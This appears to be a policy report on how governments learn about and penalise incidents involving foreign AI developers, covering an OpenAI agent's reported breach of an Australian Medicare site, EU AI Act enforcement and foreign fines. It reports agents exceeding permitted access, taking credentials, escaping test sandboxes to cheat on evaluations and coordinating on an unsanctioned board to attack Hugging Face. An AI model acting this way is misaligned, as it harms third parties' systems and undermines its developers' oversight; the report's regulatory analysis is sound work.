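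The clearest case of withdrawal is Meta's response to Canada's Online News Act, which was passed in June 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers for the journalism that appeared on them. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. Google had threatened to do the same in its search engine, but it negotiated and agreed in November to pay C$100 million a year. The companies probably responded differently because people expect a search engine to find news, while Facebook can keep most of its users with videos and posts from friends.

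Meta was probably also concerned about precedent. Canada had modelled its law on Australia's 2021 law. Meta had blocked news in Australia for about a week that year, and restored it after the government agreed to amendments. By 2023 Canada had become the second country to ask for payment, and Meta had reason to expect that a third would follow.

The comparison with frontier AI is weaker because Meta could stop carrying news without leaving Canada. If a safety law covers a developer's main models, the developer would have little left to sell after withdrawing them. If the law covers only one feature, such as agents that can operate a customer's computer, the developer could drop that feature and keep the chatbot. Withdrawal would also have a different effect on the problem the law was meant to solve. When Meta removed news, it no longer had any Canadian journalism to pay for. If OpenAI stopped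 selling in Australia, Australians would find it harder to misuse its official service, but the risk from escaped agents would remain.

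## How can a regulator learn what happens inside a company abroad?

When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health website in June 2026, nobody in the government seems to have noticed. OpenAI told the government roughly twelve weeks later, and most of what the public knows about the agent's behaviour still comes from the company.

### The Medicare breach

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's account. OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and expected it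 to use published figures. The model had trouble finding them. It then gained non-public access to the service, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

In November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. The agent got in between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Canberra time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while checking old agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for public reports of security problems. The usual figure of 84 days runs from the American date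 of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its staff read the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, started to validate it on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. That day the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in on 24 July, so it already knew that OpenAI's agents were capable of this kind of break-in. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press reports. Albanese told the public on 24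 September.

OpenAI's agents had also taken data from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. OpenAI told the Victorian department on 10 September, the bureau on 18 September and the institute on 24 September. It said the institute's case had not met its thresholds for disclosure, because the data seemed to be public, but it did not say what those thresholds were.

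Outsiders still can't check much of this account, because neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs. Journalists at The Record studied archived copies of the Medicare site and suggested that the agent might have done little more than use the site's guest access, but they published that analysis before OpenAI disclosed that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement eighteen days later listed them among the things the model took.

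OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to warn people even with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

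### What the rapid review found

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the incident with the government's cyber and AI agencies. The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, accepted them all, and published the report later. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, though it called the company's later engagement constructive. It also found that the government's well-tested procedures for malicious attacks were not designed for an incident like this one, and that officials were slow to consider what the incident meant for policy because they weren't sure how new it was.

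The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model doing things its developer didn't intend). Ministers went further and made rapid notification one of their six planned duties. The review also recommended exploring ways to encourage reports of near misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them. It suggested Australia's "limited use" rules as a model, which restrict what the Australian government can do with information that companies give its cyber agencies.

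PM&C emphasised cooperation because developers know the most about their own models. It recommended exploring staff exchanges and secondments with frontier companies, and encouraging those companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia to give the government more leverage over them. An official who spent six months at OpenAI would learn things that the company could not convey on a form. But OpenAI would choose what the official saw, and could end the secondment if a dispute began.

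The review also asked officials to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that developed a harmful model and did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". In September, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face charges, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports. By November, the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would not face charges, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether this was because OpenAI had technically broken no law,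 Williams (2026) writes in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

### Six ways to find out

A regulator has several possible sources of information besides a developer's conscience.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Who controls the flow | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Accidents the developer knows about, including those in its own laboratory | The developer | The developer doesn't notice, decides the incident isn't covered, or keeps quiet |
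| Agreement with an AI safety institute | Early access to models and informal warnings | The developer, if the agreement is voluntary | The developer can withhold a model without penalty |
| Independent evaluation | How a model behaves in tests the developer didn't choose | The evaluator, within the access it gets | The dangerous model or setting is one the evaluator never sees |
| Whistleblowers | Problems that managers have hidden or played down | The employee | The employee fears dismissal or a lawsuit, or knows only part of the story |
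| Complaints from firms that build on a model | Faults in everyday commercial use | The firm | The firm sees only released models and may not want to upset its supplier |
| The regulator's own monitoring | Intrusions and damage on local computers | The government | Officials miss the intrusion or can't trace it |

The best evidence for outside testing comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found nineteen unsanctioned agent actions in ten evaluation runs. The institute ran the agents itself, so it had their logs and didn't need a developer's account. The findings show that a government body can detect this kind of behaviour, but not how common it is in general, because testers often set tasks that push a model to its limits. They also mean that outside testing can itself harm third parties, so a reporting duty should cover evaluators as well as developers.

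Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its results. Under Australia's plan, its AI Safety Institute would assess models, and a new regulator could penalise companies that refused to allow the assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this work. Access matters at least as much, because the agent that entered the Medicare site ran on an internal model, which a right to test OpenAI's commercial products would not have covered.

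Developers can agree to give AI safety institutes access to unreleased models. In 2024, for example, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A middle power can negotiate something similar without passing a law, and engineers may speak more freely to scientists who can't fine them. But the institute's lack of enforcement powers makes these agreements weak in a crisis. If a developer doesn't mention a breach until its lawyers have finished reviewing it, the institute can't order earlier disclosure and may not know there is anything to ask about.

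Whistleblowers could help most in that case, but their legal protection usually comes from the place where they work. California's Senate Bill 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It doesn't mention foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco would therefore take a greater risk by reporting a hidden breach to the Australian government than to California's attorney general. Australia could accept anonymous tips and promise to keep names secret, and the EU's AI Office already has an anonymous channel for reports about AI models, but neither Australia nor the AI Office can get an American engineer's job back. Tips are probably most useful for helping officials decide which documents to demand.

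Firms that build on a model see how it behaves in ordinary work, sometimes before the developer does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents may not have been dangerous, but the figure suggests that a developer's own monitors miss many problems. The EU does little to collect what these firms know about the most powerful models. It requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but not deployers, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out. A middle power could easily require its own banks and hospitals to report them too, since they are within its physical reach.

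A government fully controls its own monitoring, but in Australia's case an outside group seems to have noticed more. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, said that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Better logs on government websites would help governments catch more such attempts and defend against criminals too. But the logs would rarely reveal which company's model was responsible, and they can't show what happens inside an AI company.

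#### Why the other channels make reports more honest

Mandatory reports cover the widest range of information, but they require a developer to give evidence against itself. A developer that cares only about money will report an incident when D < q × H, where D is the cost of reporting it in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, H is the cost if the developer hides it and someone finds out, and q is the chance that someone does.

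If D is $10 million and q is 5%, H has to exceed $200 million, which is probably more than a small country could collect. If whistleblowers, evaluators and better monitoring raise q to 25%, H only has to exceed $40 million. These figures are invented, but Kwon's admission that the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden suggests that q was low.

Australia's criminal proposals could discourage developers from reporting accidents. A "failure to prevent" offence raises D for a developer that reports an accident, but raises H only if the law also punishes concealment more severely. The review's proposal for protected disclosure would lower D. Complete immunity would go too far, since a careless developer could escape all consequences by reporting promptly. Greatly reducing the penalty for developers that report promptly, and imposing a separate, much heavier one for concealment, would keep some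 incentive both to prevent accidents and to report them.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic added that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Anthropic may well be right, but Australia has no independent way to confirm this.

### What should trigger a report?

A deadline is useless if the law doesn't cover the incident. The EU's definition of a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues compare with American ones, requires one of the following:

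- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's definition covers catastrophic harm, and death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. Based on OpenAI's account, the Medicare breach probably met neither the EU's definition nor California's. Australia would probably have had no right to a notice if it had copied either definition, even with a one-hour deadline.

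Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, identify several reasons why rules like these miss incidents. They designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tested them on ten real or adapted cases. The criteria called for escalation in five cases, a lower-level alert in two and no action in three. The same team wrote the criteria and scored the cases, so the exercise is better at exposing gaps than at proving that the criteria work.

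One gap is that most triggers apply only after harm has occurred. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation, even without evidence of harm, when a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, when its weights are stolen, or when the developer loses control of it. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

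Near misses are another gap. Aviation authorities investigate them without assigning blame, because the same problem could cause an accident next time. In Australia, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare site. If Transluce is right about the probing in May, a rule requiring companies to report near misses could have produced a warning weeks before the breach, but only if OpenAI had been monitoring its agents closely enough to notice.

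A duty to report every failed attempt would overwhelm the regulator, since OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of agent runs. Gomez and colleagues count a near miss only if it reveals a kind of failure that could affect other systems or countries. But their criteria excluded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, which they had labelled a near miss. A national law might be easier to apply if it used a narrower test and covered any attempt by an agent to get around access controls on a computer outside the company without the owner's permission.

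The third gap is that nobody adds up small incidents. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, but a rule applied to each image separately might never require a report. EU financial regulation addresses this problem by requiring banks to count computer failures with the same root cause together. A similar rule would suit OpenAI's contacts with the four Australian agencies. These included a website fault, some oddly exposed settings and a download of apparently public statistics, but together they showed one company's agents repeatedly going further than they should to answer research questions. OpenAI told the agencies on three dates over two weeks, and left each to work out whether its case was part of something larger.

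Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so they are poorly suited to a rule that requires companies to report incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That doesn't mean the chatbot caused them. Reporting each case would be impractical, and a single report that the problem exists would soon be out of date. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the usual rate and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure, because each company now uses its own categories.

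Whatever the law covers, developers must be able to tell when an incident meets its threshold. A threshold such as "serious harm to a person's health" leaves a lot to judgement. The EU's financial rules also use figures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure that lasts more than 24 hours. Such figures suit large failures better than break-ins, where entering one computer without permission may matter more than the number of people affected.

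### When does the clock start?

Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely in existing AI laws. New York's is 72 hours, as in many data protection and cybersecurity laws. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU allows between two and 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm. For systemic-risk models, the AI Act itself requires only that developers report "without undue delay".

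The table applies a 72-hour rule to the Medicare breach, assuming that the law covered it. All dates are Australian.

| The 72 hours start when | Starting date | Notice due | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the system | 19 June | 22 June | 80 |
| A compulsory check of agent logs, 30 days later at most, finds the breach | 19 July | 22 July | 50 |
| The developer records the breach | 12 August at the latest | 15 August | 26 |
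| The developer finishes its investigation | Not public | Possibly after 10 September | Possibly none |

OpenAI could not have obeyed the first version, because it didn't know about the breach in June. The last version would have let it do roughly what it did. Starting the clock when the developer records the breach is workable, but it gives staff a reason not to write things down. A better wording would start the clock when any employee or automated monitor has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. Under that wording, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 15 August or earlier.

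Even that shorter deadline would have removed less than a third of the delay. By Australian dates, 83 days passed between the breach and the email, and OpenAI had not recorded the problem for the first 54. A compulsory check of agent logs would therefore reduce the delay more than a shorter deadline would. It could also be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old data for misbehaviour, using around 7,000 specialised chips. Checking each month's runs as they finish should cost less than searching that backlog, but small developers might still need a simpler version.

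Australia would also need to change how it handles the notice after it arrives. If OpenAI had emailed the same inbox on 15 August, a Saturday, and the message had moved at the same speed, the prime minister's office would have heard about it around 24 August.

### What to report, and to whom

A developer's first notice of an incident should be short enough to write in an afternoon. It needs to identify the affected systems, the time of the incident, the type of model, whether the model is still running, what the developer has done to stop it, and a contact who can be reached by phone. It should also state which facts the developer hasn't confirmed. If the law demands a complete explanation within 72 hours, the company's lawyers will have a good excuse to delay.

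The full account can follow after two weeks or a month, with a continuing duty to correct mistakes. The credentials in the Medicare case show why corrections matter. A security team that believes an intruder took no credentials may leave its passwords and keys unchanged, so it needs to know immediately if that turns out to be wrong.

The developer should send the notice to both the owner of the affected system and a national contact point staffed at all hours. Services Australia was the right body to repair the website, but it had little reason to recognise an early case of a new kind of accident. The contact point could pass the notice to the cyber agency, the AI Safety Institute and the regulator on the same day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' safety arrangements, checks whether institutions have formal channels of this kind and whether governments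 publish records of the incidents reported to them. Governments should normally wait to publish until the vulnerability has been repaired, because the record would otherwise help other intruders.

The developer also has to keep the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving both the technical record, such as an agent's actions and permissions, and the organisational record, such as who approved the test and which risks they considered. Investigators could use the Medicare agent's logs to settle whether it broke in or mostly used access the site already offered. A law could require developers to keep such logs for two years and hand them over on request. The logs would still be on OpenAI's servers, so a regulator in Canberra would need some way to make the company comply.

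## How is the European Union enforcing its rules on foreign developers?

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to hand over such records if the AI Act covers the model. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers several rounds of questions but had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine.

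### Duties for general-purpose models

Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give certain information to downstream firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission lists these four basic duties on its complaints page for downstream firms. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

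These four duties mostly produce documents. The safety duties are in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
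- protect the model and the machines it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty mentions "development", and the European Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that these companies must address. A company that sells a model in Europe therefore arguably has to consider, while it is still building the model, whether the model could escape and carry out a cyberattack. The Act's research exemption leaves this argument open to challenge.

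### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires "adequate" security but sets no threshold, so a developer first decides for itself what is enough. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. It also accepts fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

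The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing the code of practice doesn't prove that a company obeys the law. Only following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that such companies might receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office would know less about how they work.

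The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Act leaves open whether they should raise or lower the fine. A signatory that kept most of its commitments could reasonably expect a lower fine, but a broken commitment might help the Commission prove negligence.

### From questions to fines

The Commission makes the decisions itself and needs no advance approval from a court or a national government. The table lists its powers roughly from mildest to most severe. The Commission can impose a fine without first using all the others.

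| Power | What the Commission can do | What has to happen first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Ask questions informally | Nothing | AI Office |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Nothing, though the AI Office may hold a dialogue | Commission |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model and demand access to it | The AI Office consults the member states; it must also have found the earlier answers insufficient or be investigating a systemic risk | AI Office for the evaluation, Commission for access |
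| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For measures against a systemic risk, an evaluation that raised serious concern | Commission |
| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market in an emergency | An urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach | Commission |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings and a chance for the company to reply | Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine |

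A request under Article 91 must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers or local representative can reply, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" as long as it doesn't give false information. The AI Act is stricter, since Article 101 also allows a fine for failing to comply with a request.

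An evaluation under Article 92 gives officials far more access. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but doesn't need its agreement. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Its procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, let it demand the model's weights and source code, access to the machines that host it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do.

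Britain's AI Security Institute has no rights comparable to those in Articles 91 to 93. But those articles don't let officials search a developer's premises, even in Europe. Officials depend on the company to hand over what they ask for, and it can be fined if it doesn't.

#### Orders and emergency measures

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives, but it omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". But it can restrict or withdraw a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", with no explicit requirement to evaluate the model first. On paper, the Commission may therefore need to do more preparation to order a fix than to order a withdrawal, though in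 practice it would want strong evidence before taking a popular model away from European businesses.

During a dialogue, a developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, which would probably suit both sides if the developer admits the problem and knows how to fix it.

The procedural rules of July 2026 let the Commission order interim measures in an emergency before it opens formal proceedings. This power doesn't appear in Articles 91 to 93 or Article 101, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission couldn't create it in rules about procedure. In April, the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) had asked for significant improvements to a draft of the rules.

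#### How a fine works

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, ignoring a request, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or disobeying an order under Article 93. It must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone meant an agent to break into a computer. Failing to take reasonable care over a test could be enough, if the Act covers the test.

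Before deciding whether to fine a company, the Commission sends it the preliminary findings, lets it see the evidence and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a fast-growing developer, the maximum therefore depends heavily on when the Commission decides. If turnover were €10 billion in 2026 and €50 billion in 2027, the maximum would be €300 million for a decision in 2027 and €1.5 billion for a decision in 2028. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

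The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other formal step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. For a breach in July 2026, the Commission could in principle impose a fine as late as July 2036, when the model would probably be obsolete.

### The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere

The incidents that led to the Commission's most pointed questions began with an OpenAI test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure environment to cheat on an evaluation. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the systems that run Hugging Face.

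METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

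A regulator may care more about the message board than the software flaw. OpenAI could say that nobody had known about the flaw, but it would find it harder to explain how hundreds of agents came to work together in a test that should have kept them apart, because OpenAI was responsible for separating and monitoring them.

Fortune (2026) reports that on 31 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Both companies disclosed their incidents before the Commission had any power to fine them. OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to a headline in the news outlet Euractiv. OpenAI may have done so as a precaution, so the notification doesn't establish whether the Act required it.

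Sol's involvement could help the Commission. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, it would be harder to argue that the test was only pre-release research. The legal dispute about unreleased models would still apply to the internal model that also took part.

### What the Commission has done since August

Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that the first requests went out on 24 August 2026. The Commission confirmed them at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and some accounts give that later date for the requests themselves. The August date also fits Euractiv's late August report *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used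 its new powers for the first time that week.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a summary of Euractiv's report, says the European Commission sent more than 30 companies questions about copyright, including the summary of training data. It sent questions about safety and security only to selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission didn't name them, and Virkkunen said it had left some developers out because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

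The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on those evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Constantin reports that Virkkunen said in a speech on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A developer could answer most of these questions with existing documents. The one about evaluators' advice is harder to answer with a policy document, because the company has to say what it did when told about a problem.

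On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. Regnier did not announce a recall, and the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

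News broke in October that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By late November, the Commission had asked for more details: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

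Those questions suggest that, about four months after the disclosures, the Commission still lacked some basic facts, since it had to ask how many incidents there had been. A good reporting duty should reveal that number in the first week.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

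Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, and a decision could take a long time. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine in the case in December 2025. If the AI cases took as long, the companies would replace the models involved several times before any fine.

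### Is the Commission being too cautious?

The AI Office's model evaluation unit, which does the most technical part of the office's job, has only 36 people, according to Stan. That may be enough to examine a few models closely, but it isn't enough to check the claims of every developer that sells in Europe. For example, the unit could not repeat OpenAI's search of its old agent runs. It would have to choose samples and ask OpenAI to explain them.

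The Commission was expanding the AI Office in July, according to Fortune, and it has invited bids from outside firms for technical assistance, with one contract reserved for testing AI agents. Mätzler writes that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from firms that build on models. These channels could be especially useful to a small team because they would help it decide what to investigate.

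In November, three AI policy and safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories ask the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

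EU enforcement depends on what companies declare, since even the 10^25 FLOP threshold works mainly through developers' own notices. But the Commission can already check such claims by demanding training records and testing the models itself. It needs enough staff to do this and must be willing to start.

Before its enforcement powers began, the European Commission said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical dialogues were a first tool of choice. It said it would continue or even intensify them, and use its formal powers only where dialogues weren't sufficient. Engineers may explain a weakness more openly if they don't expect every answer to become evidence for a fine. The AI Office also learns from dialogues what good practice looks like, which it needs to know before it can call another company negligent.

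The Commission also has good legal reasons for caution. The research exemption might defeat a case about a test, and losing its first case in court would make its later threats less credible. The five-year limit lets it spend another few months on the evidence with little legal disadvantage. It also has to consider American pressure over its digital rules.

These reasons justify taking time to decide on fines, but not a long delay in finding out what happened. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered inadequate, so by the Commission's own test it was time to use formal powers. If the replies to its requests are also inadequate, the Office can conduct an evaluation under Article 92.

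The Commission could start by evaluating the models both companies now sell in Europe. This would avoid most of the argument about research, because the Act plainly covers those models. If evaluators had the same access as employees, they could check whether the models still try to get around restrictions and whether the developers' monitors detect the attempts. They could then find out whether the same weakness had reached European customers, though not exactly what an internal prototype did in July. A fine two years later would punish the companies but might not reveal this.

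The Commission also has to avoid treating disclosure as a reason for suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic are answering questions about incidents they disclosed themselves. A developer that had a similar incident and did not disclose it might have received only the general questions, or none. Using the whistleblower channel and asking every frontier developer the same questions about incidents would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

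### Have Chinese developers been asked anything?

The European Union has probably sent requests to foreign developers, but there is no public confirmation. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models "around the world", Constantin reports, but she did not name any companies. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had replied by publication. These are only the companies Euractiv chose to ask, so it is also unclear whether three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, received requests.

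TIC's en la Web reports that the copyright requests were aimed especially at companies that had not joined the AI Office's voluntary dialogues or published summaries of their training data. Some Chinese developers may fit that description, but so may smaller companies elsewhere.

The same duties apply to a Chinese developer that places a model on the EU market, but the Commission may have much less leverage over it. OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish subsidiaries and large European revenues. A Chinese company might offer its model's weights as a free download, earn almost nothing in Europe and appoint no representative. The Commission could still send questions to the company's headquarters and fine it for not answering, but might have no way to collect the fine.

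## What happens if a foreign company does not pay a fine?

If a fined company has no money or property in the regulator's country, the regulator can collect only with help from a court abroad, usually in the company's home country, and that court will normally refuse.

### Why a fine doesn't travel

The rule against enforcing another country's penal law dates back at least to 1825, when the American chief justice, John Marshall, wrote that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Courts in Britain, Australia and elsewhere apply the same rule to taxes and to other claims that only a government can make. Under the *Lotus* judgment, a state may not use force in another state's territory, and a judge who collected a foreign fine would be using force there on the foreign state's behalf. The judge would also have to decide which foreign policies deserve help, because some requests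 might come from governments punishing their critics.

Whether a law counts as penal depends on its purpose. New York once made company directors who signed false statements about the firm's capital personally liable for its debts. A creditor, Huntington, won a judgment under this law against a director, Attrill, and tried to collect in Maryland and Ontario. Attrill argued that the law was penal. In the 1890s the US Supreme Court and the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from Ontario, both rejected his argument because the money compensated a creditor and didn't go to the state.

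A statute in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes this distinction. It generally requires the state's courts to recognise foreign judgments for money, but excludes taxes and any "fine or other penalty". An Australian hospital that won damages from OpenAI could therefore ask a Californian court to make the company pay. The hospital would have to show that the Australian proceedings were fair and that the Australian court had proper jurisdiction over OpenAI. An Australian regulator with a penalty order couldn't use the statute.

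Awards to private parties can be enforced abroad even when they look like penalties. A French court ordered a San Francisco art publisher to pay €2 million, calculated per violation, for reprinting photographs of Picasso's works. In 2016 an American appeals court held that this was not a fine, because the money went to the copyright owner. The two sides were still litigating the award in 2022.

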